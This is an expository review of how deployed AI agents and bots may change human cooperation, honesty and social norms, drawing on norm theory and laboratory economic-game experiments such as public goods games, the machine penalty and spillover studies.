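# Whether deployed AI agents change the ethical norms of the people who deal with them

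## What a social norm is and what would count as changing one

Software agents are programs that act or converse with some independence. Some are short scripts that make the same move in a game every time. Others run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and can negotiate, give advice or carry out tasks for their users. People now deal with agents at work, on the road, in online games and in private conversation, and behavioural scientists have begun to study how this affects people. Some of them study the effects on ethics, such as whether people share less with others, lie more, cooperate more readily or speak more rudely after dealing with an agent.

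Whether agents change ethical norms is a harder question than whether they change someone's behaviour. A driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car because he is sure it will brake has changed his driving, but the norm of giving way changes only when drivers in general come to expect something different of one another. Experimenters can easily overlook this difference because conduct is easiest to record, while a norm exists largely in people's beliefs about each other.

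### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know that the rule applies to such situations and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it. For some people these two beliefs are sufficient, while others will comply only if they also think that somebody may reward them for complying or punish them for a breach. In either case, a person who stopped believing that others follow the rule, or that others think she ought to, would no longer want to follow it.

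People differ in how many others they count as "enough." Under this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anybody obeys it, because it requires only that many people would comply under the right conditions. They actually comply only when they believe those conditions hold. An agent could therefore damage a norm in two ways. It might persuade people that others have stopped complying, in which case learning that others do comply could restore the old conduct. Or it might do deeper damage by wearing away the conditional preference itself, which would end the norm.

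A customer who joins the end of the line at a bakery usually does so because the other customers do and because she believes they think she should. If she moved to a town where everybody crowded the counter and nobody minded, she would soon crowd it too. For her, "first come, first served" is a social norm. If she also buys the same loaf every morning, that is a habit, since she would buy it whatever the other customers did. Another customer might wait his turn even in that town, where he would be the only one waiting and might miss out on bread, because he thinks that pushing in wrongs the people ahead of him. He is acting on a private moral conviction. Unlike the rules of an ordinary queue, a by-law that fined drivers for jumping the line at a ferry terminal would be a legal rule, with an author, a text and an official penalty. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes a surprisingly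 complex set of unwritten rules and exceptions that keep queues stable without help from the state.

Psychologists have tested what happens when somebody breaks those rules. In the 1980s Stanley Milgram and his colleagues pushed into 129 queues at train stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Jarrett (2008) recounts in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* that people were far more likely to react to an intruder directly in front of them than to one several places ahead, although the delay was the same. Lost time alone cannot explain that difference. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, presented scenarios of line-jumping to fans who were waiting overnight for good places at a concert. The fans were as upset about someone who barged in behind them as about someone who barged in ahead. They were reacting to imagined intrusions and had an unusual amount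 invested in their queue, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would do in an ordinary queue. But an intruder behind you doesn't delay you, so the fans' annoyance is hard to explain without a belief about what people ought to do.

Social norms are hard to separate from moral ones. As a rough test, Bicchieri (2014) asks in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* whether "others did it" counts as an excuse. It does for someone who hasn't paid dues to a club where nobody pays, but not for someone who has done another person serious and needless harm. She doubts that anyone can draw the line sharply, which matters here because many of the experiments on agents concern honesty and fairness, and plenty of people would call those moral matters. If people's commitment to honesty were unconditional, dealing with a lying machine should not change it. Yet Bicchieri reports that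 people's behavior tends not to correlate with their personal beliefs about honesty, though it does correlate with their beliefs about what their group approves of. Finding out whether a rule is open to influence therefore requires testing whether compliance changes when expectations change, since the rule's subject matter doesn't settle the question.

The definition also raises a difficulty specific to software, because it refers to a population and it is unclear whether an agent belongs to it. Someone who sees a delivery robot push into a queue learns something about delivery robots. She may also revise her beliefs about people if she treats the robot as one of the crowd, takes its conduct as a sign of what its owners find acceptable, or fails to notice that it is a machine. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens.

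### Four games

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a handful of games that participants play for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. *The Rules We Live By* gives these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 4 |
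| You defect | You get 4, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You earn more by defecting either way. Two players who both reason like this earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

A norm of cooperation changes how players rank the outcomes of the same game. In Bicchieri's account, a player who accepts the norm and holds the matching expectations likes mutual cooperation best and mutual defection second. Defecting against a cooperator drops to third because it now brings sanctions, and cooperating with a defector remains the worst outcome. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their move alone. Which one they reach depends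 on what each expects of the other. This gives a theoretical reason to think that a badly behaved agent might have effects beyond its own moves. If it lowers people's expectations of one another, it can tip them from mutual cooperation into mutual defection, even though nobody's money payoffs have changed.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a version with groups of three people and one bot (a scripted agent with a fixed strategy). Each player receives 100 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally among all four players, regardless of who contributed. A player who contributes *c* tokens ends the round with 100 − *c* + (1.5 ÷ 4) × the total contributions. Each token in the pot returns only 0.375 of a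 token to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it. Yet each player finishes with 150 tokens if all four give everything, and with only 100 if nobody gives anything. A lone free-rider among three full contributors finishes with 212.5, while the others get 112.5. Many people respond with conditional cooperation, giving more when the others have given more and less when the others have given less.

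In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10, decides how much to give to another player, and keeps the rest. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. Since the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, any gift needs another explanation, such as concern for the recipient or respect for a norm of sharing.

Researchers often measure honesty with die rolls. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. A student who rolled a 2 could report a 5 and gain 3 francs without anyone being able to prove the lie. The amount of lying can still be estimated from the whole group's reports. If 600 people all reported honestly, about 100 should report a 6; if only 40 do, about 60 have probably claimed a better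 number. Using similar reasoning, the paper estimated that about 39 per cent of participants were honest and about 20 per cent lied for the full amount. About another 20 per cent lied for less than the maximum, for example by claiming 4 francs when they could have claimed 5.

This restraint is very general. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, pooled die-roll and coin-flip experiments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made no difference. There is therefore a good deal of honesty for a corrupting agent to erode, but the experiments don't show why people are honest. People may tell the truth about the die because they think others would, because they want to think well of themselves, or because lying seems wrong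 to them whatever anyone else does. Only the first of these motives fits the definition of a social norm.

### Measuring what people jointly expect

Conduct can mislead an observer even about whether a norm exists. The Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. They did this because they had a norm of reciprocity, but an observer who counted favours given and returned would have seen very few and might have concluded that they had no such norm.

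Asking people for their own opinion has a different weakness, which is that it misses what they expect of others. In the early 1970s, according to *The Rules We Live By*, all the landlords in an Oregon study said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A poll of the landlords' own views would have shown no obstacle to unmarried tenants.

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) presented a way around both problems. Respondents read about a person who faces a choice and rated every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. To earn the bonus, a respondent has to guess what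 the others will answer, while they try to guess the same about her, rather than report her own opinion. If the group shares a view of what is proper, that view is the obvious answer to coordinate on. Where no shared view exists, or where people find some other way to coordinate, the ratings do not describe a norm.

The first test used two versions of the dictator game. In one, the dictator starts with $10, the recipient starts with nothing, and the dictator may give. In the other, both start with $5, and the dictator may give or take. Giving $2 in the first version and taking $3 in the second both leave the dictator with $8 and the recipient with $2. On a scale of appropriateness from −1 to 1, respondents rated giving the $2 at −0.44 and taking the $3 at −0.67. The most common answer was "somewhat inappropriate" for the first and "very inappropriate" for the second. These respondents never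 played the game, but their ratings helped predict how other people played it.

To make such predictions, Krupka and Weber assume that the value of an action *a* to a player is V(π(*a*)) + γN(*a*), where π(*a*) is the money the action brings, V is the value the player puts on that money, N(*a*) is the shared rating of the action, and γ is how much the player cares about doing what others find appropriate. Across several experiments, they estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. If people share less after playing with a selfish bot, they may have come to believe that others find selfishness more acceptable, which is a change in N and so in the norm. Or they may see the norm as before but care less about it, which is a change in γ. The amount shared would look the same in both cases, so N has to be measured separately to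 tell them apart.

There is some evidence that the method picks up something common to a group. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and got stable results across the three, although the first two had money at stake. However, the ratings cover only normative expectations. To learn what people think others actually do, researchers have to ask them directly, as Mutzner and colleagues did in addition to collecting ratings.

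Reports of such experiments often use two statistics. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. If cooperation rises from 50 per cent (odds of 1) to 60 per cent (odds of 1.5), the odds ratio is 1.5. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers commonly treat 0.2 as small.

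### From changed conduct to a changed norm

Suppose an airport installs an automatic gate that admits whoever reaches it first, including people who push in, and after a week travellers are pushing in at the gate. Their behaviour has changed while the agent is present, which is the easiest kind of effect to produce and record. Now suppose the same travellers go home and push in at the bakery, ahead of people who have never seen the gate. Researchers call it spillover when an encounter with a machine changes how a person treats someone who had no part in it. The norm of queueing has changed only if the bakery's customers in general, including those who never fly, come to believe that people push in and that few others mind, and still believe it months later.

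Evidence at one of these levels does not establish the next. Travellers may push in at the gate only because it lets them, while their expectations of other people stay the same. Spillover may fade by the next morning, or be limited to a few people whose behaviour everyone else still disapproves of. Most experiments measure only conduct in the agent's presence, or at best spillover to a third person soon afterwards. A few measure expectations. Mutzner and colleagues did, but only at the end of a single session and only among people who had played. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) set out to create a norm by having participants chat with several agents that discussed donating to charity. If this worked, participants would come away with a new idea of what others approve of, but it would be a norm only if people who never joined the chat shared it.

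An agent's role partly determines what it can affect. Behavioural scientists have distinguished four roles in which a machine, like a human being, can lead people to act unethically. A role model behaves in a way that people copy. An adviser recommends a course of action. A partner acts together with a person for their common benefit, and a delegate carries out a task the person has handed over. One can add a fifth role, the rule enforcer, which states a rule, penalises people who break it, or leaves them unpunished.

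The roles relate to different parts of the definition. A role model mainly shows people what others do, provided they count it among those others. An adviser can also tell them what is acceptable. Partners and delegates may change what people do without changing what they expect others to do or to think acceptable. A shopkeeper who lets a program set her prices may end up in a cartel while still believing that price-fixing is wrong and that everybody thinks so. An enforcer affects the sanctions, which are the deciding reason some people comply.

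People judge the same technology differently depending on its role. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, applied the Krupka and Weber method to language models that make decisions on a person's behalf. When the model divided the money in a dictator game, respondents rated its offers as less appropriate than identical offers from a person, although the most common rating was the same. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can enforce fairness by refusing an offer and leaving both sides with nothing, respondents rated a refusal by the model as no less appropriate than one by a person. These ratings concern what a model may do for its user, and people could hold them without changing what they expect of each other. They do suggest that people would resist an agent less when it enforces fairness than when it divides the money.

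## How bots in a group affect cooperation and coordination

Suppose three people and a bot play the public goods game, and each person puts in 40 of their 100 tokens. The pot holds 120 tokens if the bot puts in nothing and 220 if it puts in all 100 of its own. When the bot puts in nothing, a player who sees each contribution knows that one other member gave nothing and two gave 40. A player who sees only the total can work out that the other three gave 80 between them, about 27 each, and may conclude that the whole group is stingy. Either way, she revises her guess about the next round, and if she is a conditional cooperator, she gives less. The others then see a smaller pot and cut their own contributions.

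This chain can fail at several steps. The player may not notice the bot's effect on the total. If she knows it is a bot, she may decide that she can learn nothing about the people from its conduct. She may keep giving the same amount out of habit. Or she may take advantage of a generous bot instead of matching it.

### A bot hidden in the total

Mutzner and colleagues studied the case in which players see only the total. Their bot always gave 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told 122 of the 236 participants that the fourth player was an AI and the other 114 that it was human, and told no one its strategy. Because people often cooperate less with machines in two-player games, the researchers predicted that people would also contribute less in a group with an AI.

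Under both labels, contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 over the ten rounds. People in the AI groups gave 0.4 of a token less on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had set 5 tokens as the smallest difference that would matter, and the whole interval lies inside that limit. They could therefore rule out a larger effect, which is stronger than failing to find one, although they had not preregistered this test.

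Each participant then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of the same group. The label again made no significant difference, and it didn't change what participants believed about each other. The median guess at what others had given was 40.8 tokens, which was almost exactly right, and the median guess at what others thought people should give was 45.6. The only survey answer that differed was that people in the AI groups agreed slightly less that they had adjusted their behaviour to what the group expected of them. With so many questions, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

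More surprisingly, the bot's strategy made little difference. Groups with the fully generous bot were at the top of a narrow range, but groups with the free-riding bot were in the middle of it. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the two other humans and the anonymous total diluted the bot's influence. That is surely part of the reason, but switching the bot from free-riding to full generosity adds 100 tokens to the pot every round, which is hard to miss. Another reason, judging by their estimates, is that the players were weak conditional cooperators. A player gave only about 0.14 of a token more for each extra token the others had given in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token she herself had given. If the first figure describes a response to the average of the other three players, a bot that gave 100 tokens instead of none would raise that average by 33 and her next contribution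 by less than 5.

The comparison of strategies also rests on less evidence than the number of participants suggests. Three people who share a pot for ten rounds influence each other, so the independent unit is the group. There were about 79 groups, or some 26 for each strategy and 13 for each combination of strategy and label. The paper instead treats every person as independent, counting about 40 observations per combination, and its statistical model has no term for the group, so the results look more precise than they are. The finding about labels would probably hold after a correction. If the average contributions of people in the same group had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen by about a fifth and still fit within 5 tokens, though with a correlation of 0.5 it would extend slightly past that limit. The finding about strategies is weaker. Even without a correction, the interval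 for the effect of replacing the fully generous bot with the matching one ran from 8 tokens less to almost 3 more. The model also holds the others' previous contributions constant, although a bot's strategy could affect players mainly through those contributions.

### Bots whose contributions everyone can see

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, arranged 24 players in a network so that each shared a public goods game with five neighbours and could see what each neighbour gave. In some sessions, four of the players were programs that gave either the full 10 points or nothing in every round. Nearly every human had exactly one program as a neighbour and did not know it. In all five network layouts, people gave more when the programs gave the full amount and less when the programs gave nothing.

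A visible bot among five neighbours shifted contributions, while a hidden one among three partners barely changed them. Visibility is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the experiments differed in other ways too. For instance, Suri and Watts recruited from a panel of 152 experienced players, some of whom played dozens of times.

To test whether generosity spreads, Suri and Watts moved the four generous programs into two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two generous neighbours and others had none but were connected to somebody who did. People in the second group gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games, whereas they would have given more if cooperation were contagious. People next to two generous programs gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts think that too many unconditional givers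 tempt people to free-ride.

Fowler and Christakis had earlier reported that cooperation spread up to three steps through a network. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, Suri and Watts attributed their different result to differences in method. Their players kept the same partners for ten rounds, while nobody in the earlier study met the same partner twice.

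Telling people that a crowd consists of bots may barely change how they respond to it. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,997 people each faced 20 scripted bots in a game where the less popular choice paid more. Over 11 rounds, the share of bots that cooperated rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The researchers told half the participants that their opponents were bots. This changed what participants believed about their opponents, but it changed how often they cooperated by only about one percentage point.

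Verginer and colleagues also conclude that 30 per cent of participants followed the majority against their own interest, but that figure is doubtful. They counted anyone who cooperated more often once most of the bots had begun to cooperate, and a player who tossed a coin every round would meet that test more than a third of the time. The bots' cooperation also only ever rose, so participants who followed the majority can't be distinguished from those who became more cooperative as the game went on.

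### Bots that change who is connected to whom

A bot can also affect cooperation without setting an example. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, put 16 people in a network and gave each of them one bot as an extra neighbour. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. After each round, some players could also make or break a link.

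In groups without bots, cooperation fell by almost half. Bots that always cooperated did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying their neighbour's last move. The researchers then programmed bots to offer their human neighbours extra chances to change their links, which people could decline.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
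|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators gives some cooperators more defectors as neighbors, and they stop cooperating. Breaking links to defectors has the opposite effect because it raises the share of cooperators around a person, who then loses less by cooperating. The random offers gave people just as many chances to change their links, so the extra chances may explain why cooperation stopped falling but not why it rose.

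In a further experiment, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It first offered people the chance to cut ties with defectors. Once a person was linked only to cooperators, it offered to introduce another. By the end, more than half its offers were introductions, which had failed when bots made them from the start.

These bots don't seem to have changed people's rule of conduct. People still cooperated when their neighbours did, but the bots changed who those neighbours were. Shirado and Christakis call this a form of decentralised ostracism. It may have worked partly as a sanction, because defectors could see that they lost neighbours by defecting. People's choices alone don't show whether they came to disapprove of defection more strongly or only had more cooperative neighbours. With eight groups per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 36 and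 79 per cent is large.

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Shirado and Christakis, showed that a bot's influence can spread further when nobody has a reason to free-ride. Groups of 20 solved a colouring puzzle in which each player chose green, orange or purple and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. Players earned more the sooner everyone in the network had a different colour from all of their neighbours. Groups often got stuck with one pair of neighbours still sharing a colour, a clash that no single player could remove by changing colour. Someone then had to make a change that temporarily made things worse so that the others could adjust their colours.

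The researchers replaced three of the players with bots that picked the colour with the fewest clashes. Some of these bots ignored the rule and chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Bots that chose at random 10 per cent of the time and held the best-connected positions cut the median solution time from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 puzzles within the five-minute limit, compared with 20 of 30 when all the players were human. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position helped significantly. One significant result in nine comparisons could be due to chance, but a test across all the conditions also found a difference, and a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots produced similar solution times.

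The slightly random bots changed how people played with each other. Humans in central positions became more willing to try an apparently wrong colour, those at the edge became less willing, and persistent colour conflicts were resolved even between people with no link to a bot. Suri and Watts had explained why this might happen in a coordination game but not in a public goods game. A player whose neighbour changes colour has a reason to respond, which gives the next player a reason too, while a player whose neighbour becomes more generous can just keep the extra money. The right amount of randomness varies. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, studied populations made up entirely of programs and found that the benefit depended on how the randomness entered the agents' decisions and on the population.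 The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied Shirado and Christakis's participants were with the players around them.

### The machine penalty

In most of these experiments people did not know that they were playing with a bot. When they do know, they often cooperate less, which researchers call the machine penalty. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found across nine experiments that participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, so distrust did not explain their behaviour. They took advantage of the AI, though only when they gained by doing so, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting the AI. In Bicchieri's terms, they had the empirical expectation that the AI would cooperate, but they did not feel bound to cooperate in return.

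This may be reasonable, since a program has no use for money, so two groups of researchers designed games in which a machine acts for a person. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, used one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which an artificial agent plays on behalf of a human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT decide in place of a participant's partner in several two-player games. The 3,552 participants became less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative, and coordinated less well. The idea that nobody gets hurt can't explain this, because the partner was still a person. Perhaps people resent a partner who leaves the decision to a machine, or stop thinking about the partner. Yet participants often let ChatGPT decide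 for them, especially when their partner would not find out.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) found the penalty in the United States but not in Japan, where people cooperated equally with human and artificial partners. Mutzner and colleagues cite *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), a prisoner's dilemma study with 402 people, as another case in which cooperation with human and AI partners did not differ significantly.

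A norm also depends on how bystanders react to a breach. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, using a game with four roles. A "helper" decides whether to split some money equally with a "beneficiary" who has none. A "punisher" can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a helper who refuses to split. A "trustor" then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to entrust to that player. Bots could fill any role except trustor.

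People shared with 86 per cent of human beneficiaries and 59 per cent of bots. Punishers penalised 48 per cent of those who had refused to share with a human, but only 27 per cent of those who had refused a bot. Trustors were also more lenient towards people who had refused a bot, entrusting them with 27 per cent of their money, compared with 14 per cent for people who had refused a human. Punishing selfishness towards a human raised trust in the punisher by 21 percentage points, while punishing selfishness towards a bot raised it by 5. People therefore have less incentive to share with bots, and less incentive to punish those who don't.

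Much less changed when the bot was the one expected to share. Punishers penalised selfish bots 42 per cent of the time and selfish people 48 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant. People thus applied the norm of sharing to bots but gave bots little protection under it. Helpers' reasons were consistent with this, as 47 per cent mentioned moral or other general principles when everyone in the game was human, compared with 21 per cent when the beneficiary was a bot.

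Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure what others thought proper in such a mixed society. When asked how many participants believed that helpers should share, trustors guessed too low in every condition. Sharing also gained helpers more trust from trustors who guessed higher. When trustors learned that 93 per cent of people in an earlier study favoured sharing, the trust that bots gained by sharing rose from 44 to 55 percentage points, but the gain for people who shared with bots did not change significantly. In a second experiment, with a vaguer message about "the majority", the gain for people who shared with bots was 46 points instead of 37, but bots did not benefit. Both analyses kept only participants who believed the message, which partly undoes the random assignment in the second experiment. Correcting people's beliefs about the norm may help, but neither effect appeared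 in both experiments.

### Fair agents that sometimes break their word

If people take advantage of kind machines, less accommodating ones might do better. Wang, Song and colleagues tested this idea with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024). Each student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and the two exchanged four messages before choosing. Some students played with other people and some with agents built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers instructed the agents to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own.

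When students knew what they were playing with, they cooperated much less with selfish agents (Cohen's *d* of 0.97) and clearly less with cooperative agents (0.52) than they did with people. The gap with fair agents was 0.11 and not significant, so any difference was small, though this doesn't prove there was none.

Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than any other partners, including humans, but occasionally broke them. People who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to avoiding risk or unequal outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that the agents were practising strong reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and stopping when they don't. On this view, a partner that always keeps its word fails because people can betray it without consequences.

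The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. People cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises and less with those that broke none or many. But agents that broke different numbers of promises usually also had different instructions and wrote different messages, so something else about the fair agents may have led people to cooperate. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that varied only the number of broken promises. The label is unlikely to fully account for the result, since the published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, reports that the main results held when participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. People may have been tempted to free-ride on the cooperative agents, as Suri and Watts saw among people with two generous neighbours.

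Wang and colleagues also say that fair agents established cooperation as a social norm. To measure this, they paid students a bonus for correctly estimating how often other participants in the same condition cooperated. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, above even those who had played with people, although the two groups cooperated about equally often. These estimates are empirical expectations, which are only half of a norm. They also concern how people treat fair agents, not how people treat each other, because the other participants in that condition had played only with fair agents.

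### Telling people that a partner is a bot

Several of these findings seem to support concealing that a partner is a bot. In one experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players were told, truthfully or falsely, that their partner was a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players knew they were bots, and further play did not overcome the players' initial bias. Dvorak and colleagues also found no drop in cooperation when people were unsure whether they faced a person or a language model.

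On the other hand, the bots that helped people cut ties with defectors worked just as well when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The same was true of the bots in the colouring puzzle. The benefit didn't depend on people giving something up for the bot in either case. Telling people that they are dealing with a bot seems to do the most harm when cooperating means sacrificing something for the bot or the person behind it.

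Concealing that some members of a group are bots does harm of its own. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) measured this harm with 675 participants in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In their game, a selector has 10 points and can keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If the selector gives them away, the points triple, and the chosen candidate decides how many of the 30 to return. Before deciding, the selector can ask each candidate a question. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o, and nobody told the selectors this.

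The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. The bots were recognisable, since their messages were more than twice as long as the humans'. Selectors still chose people about as often as bots. They had not connected the higher returns with the bots. In the first round they expected 11.8 points from human candidates, which was roughly right. By the last round they expected 13.7, while the humans were returning 9.7. They also underestimated the bots throughout. In groups without bots, selectors' expectations matched what candidates returned.

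In this experiment, hidden agents raised people's expectations of other people, but those expectations were mistaken. The human candidates returned slightly less than candidates in all-human groups, though the difference was not significant. Jiang and colleagues warn that untrustworthy people could exploit such misplaced trust until trust in general collapses, but their experiment did not run long enough to test that.

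In a second study, the bots in half the groups were labelled. Selectors who could see the labels preferred humans at first, giving them 59 per cent of investments in the first two rounds but 42 per cent in the last five. On average, these selectors missed out on 2.7 points compared with the best available choice, while selectors without labels missed out on 3.9. Unlike players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they could compare labelled bots and labelled humans side by side, which may be why they overcame their bias. They learned a good deal about the bots from the labels, but the labels did not significantly reduce their overestimation of people.

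## How dealing with an agent affects the treatment of other people

Taking advantage of a bot does little harm if the player goes on treating other people as she always has. To test whether she does, experimenters pair her with a new human partner who had no part in her dealings with the bot. She might copy the bot's behaviour, becoming more selfish after a selfish bot and more cooperative after a cooperative one. But people also tend to behave less prosocially towards machines than towards humans, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (2026) puts this machine penalty at medium to large. If the penalty carried over to her new partner, even a perfectly behaved bot would leave her less cooperative.

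### Ten rounds with a bot, then ten with a stranger

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, looked for both effects in two preregistered experiments with 4,171 adults in the United States. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner whom the researchers introduced as either a robot or another participant. Every partner was actually a program, so the supposed humans behaved exactly like the bots. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a real participant.

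In the first ten rounds, people cooperated less with bots than with supposed humans, and they increasingly exploited bots that always cooperated. But they were more patient with bots that always defected. By the seventh round of the first experiment, they cooperated more often with these bots than with supposed humans who also always defected. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people were trying to coax the bots into cooperating, or that they tolerated conduct from a bot that they would not accept from a person.

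Both kinds of spillover then appeared in the rounds with the new human partner. The table gives the odds ratios for cooperating with that partner.

| First partner | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bot, compared with a supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Played tit for tat, compared with random play | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated, compared with random play | 1.86 | 1.60 |

The researchers found no significant difference in the effect of the first partner's strategy, whether that partner was a bot or a supposed human.

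In the second experiment, the benefits of a good first partner soon faded. The benefit of a partner who played tit for tat was gone by the fifth round with the new partner, and the benefit of one who always cooperated was gone by the third. People whose first partner had always defected initially cooperated as much as people whose first partner had played at random, but they cooperated less from the fourth round until the end. Perhaps they gave the new partner a fair chance at first but lost patience sooner. The whole session took about 13 minutes on average, so this difference was observed for only a few minutes.

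The second experiment was meant to fix a weakness in the first. Someone who has just played with a bot may doubt that the next partner is a person, so her lower cooperation could be the ordinary machine penalty, applied to a human she mistakes for a machine. Harrell and Traeger asked participants at the end how real each partner had seemed, and those who had started with a bot rated their second, human partner as slightly less real. The lower cooperation remained after a statistical control for suspicion, but participants gave these ratings only after playing, when an uncooperative partner may have come to seem robotic.

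The pairing in the first experiment may have made this worse, because people always met someone who had been through the same treatment. Two players who had just faced a bot that always defected could easily confirm each other's low expectations, and each could conclude that the other was a machine. In the second experiment, the researchers paired people regardless of their earlier treatment. The bot and human groups then no longer differed significantly in suspicion, but the spillover persisted, though it was weaker.

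The second experiment also assigned people to treatments individually, whereas the first assigned whole sessions of about 50 people. The first experiment had only about 40 sessions for its eight treatments, and the statistical model that Harrell and Traeger describe does not account for differences between sessions. The odds ratios from the second experiment are therefore more reliable.

To learn why bots had this effect, the researchers measured empathy in the second experiment. Before play began, participants rated how compassionate they felt towards their partner and how hard they were trying to see the world through the partner's eyes. People who expected a bot scored lower, and people with lower scores later cooperated less with the human partner. Adjusting for these scores moved the odds ratio for having had a bot from 0.74 to 0.82, which reduces the effect by about a third on the logarithmic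 scale. But the researchers did not assign empathy at random, and people who feel compassion for "Robot M" may simply cooperate with everybody.

### A good bot compared with a good human

To convert these odds ratios into probabilities, suppose that people cooperate with a stranger half the time, which is odds of 1, after playing with a supposed human who chose at random. Playing with a bot instead multiplies the odds by 0.74, which lowers the probability to about 43 per cent (0.74 ÷ 1.74). Playing with a supposed human who plays tit for tat multiplies the odds by 1.93, which raises the probability to about 66 per cent. A bot that plays tit for tat combines the two effects, which gives odds of 1.43 and a probability of about 59 per cent.

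| First partner | Played at random | Played tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed human | 50% | 66% |
| Bot | 43% | 59% |

On these figures, a well-behaved bot leaves people more cooperative than an erratic human does, but less cooperative than an equally well-behaved human. Designers can therefore offset the effect of using a bot by making it behave well.

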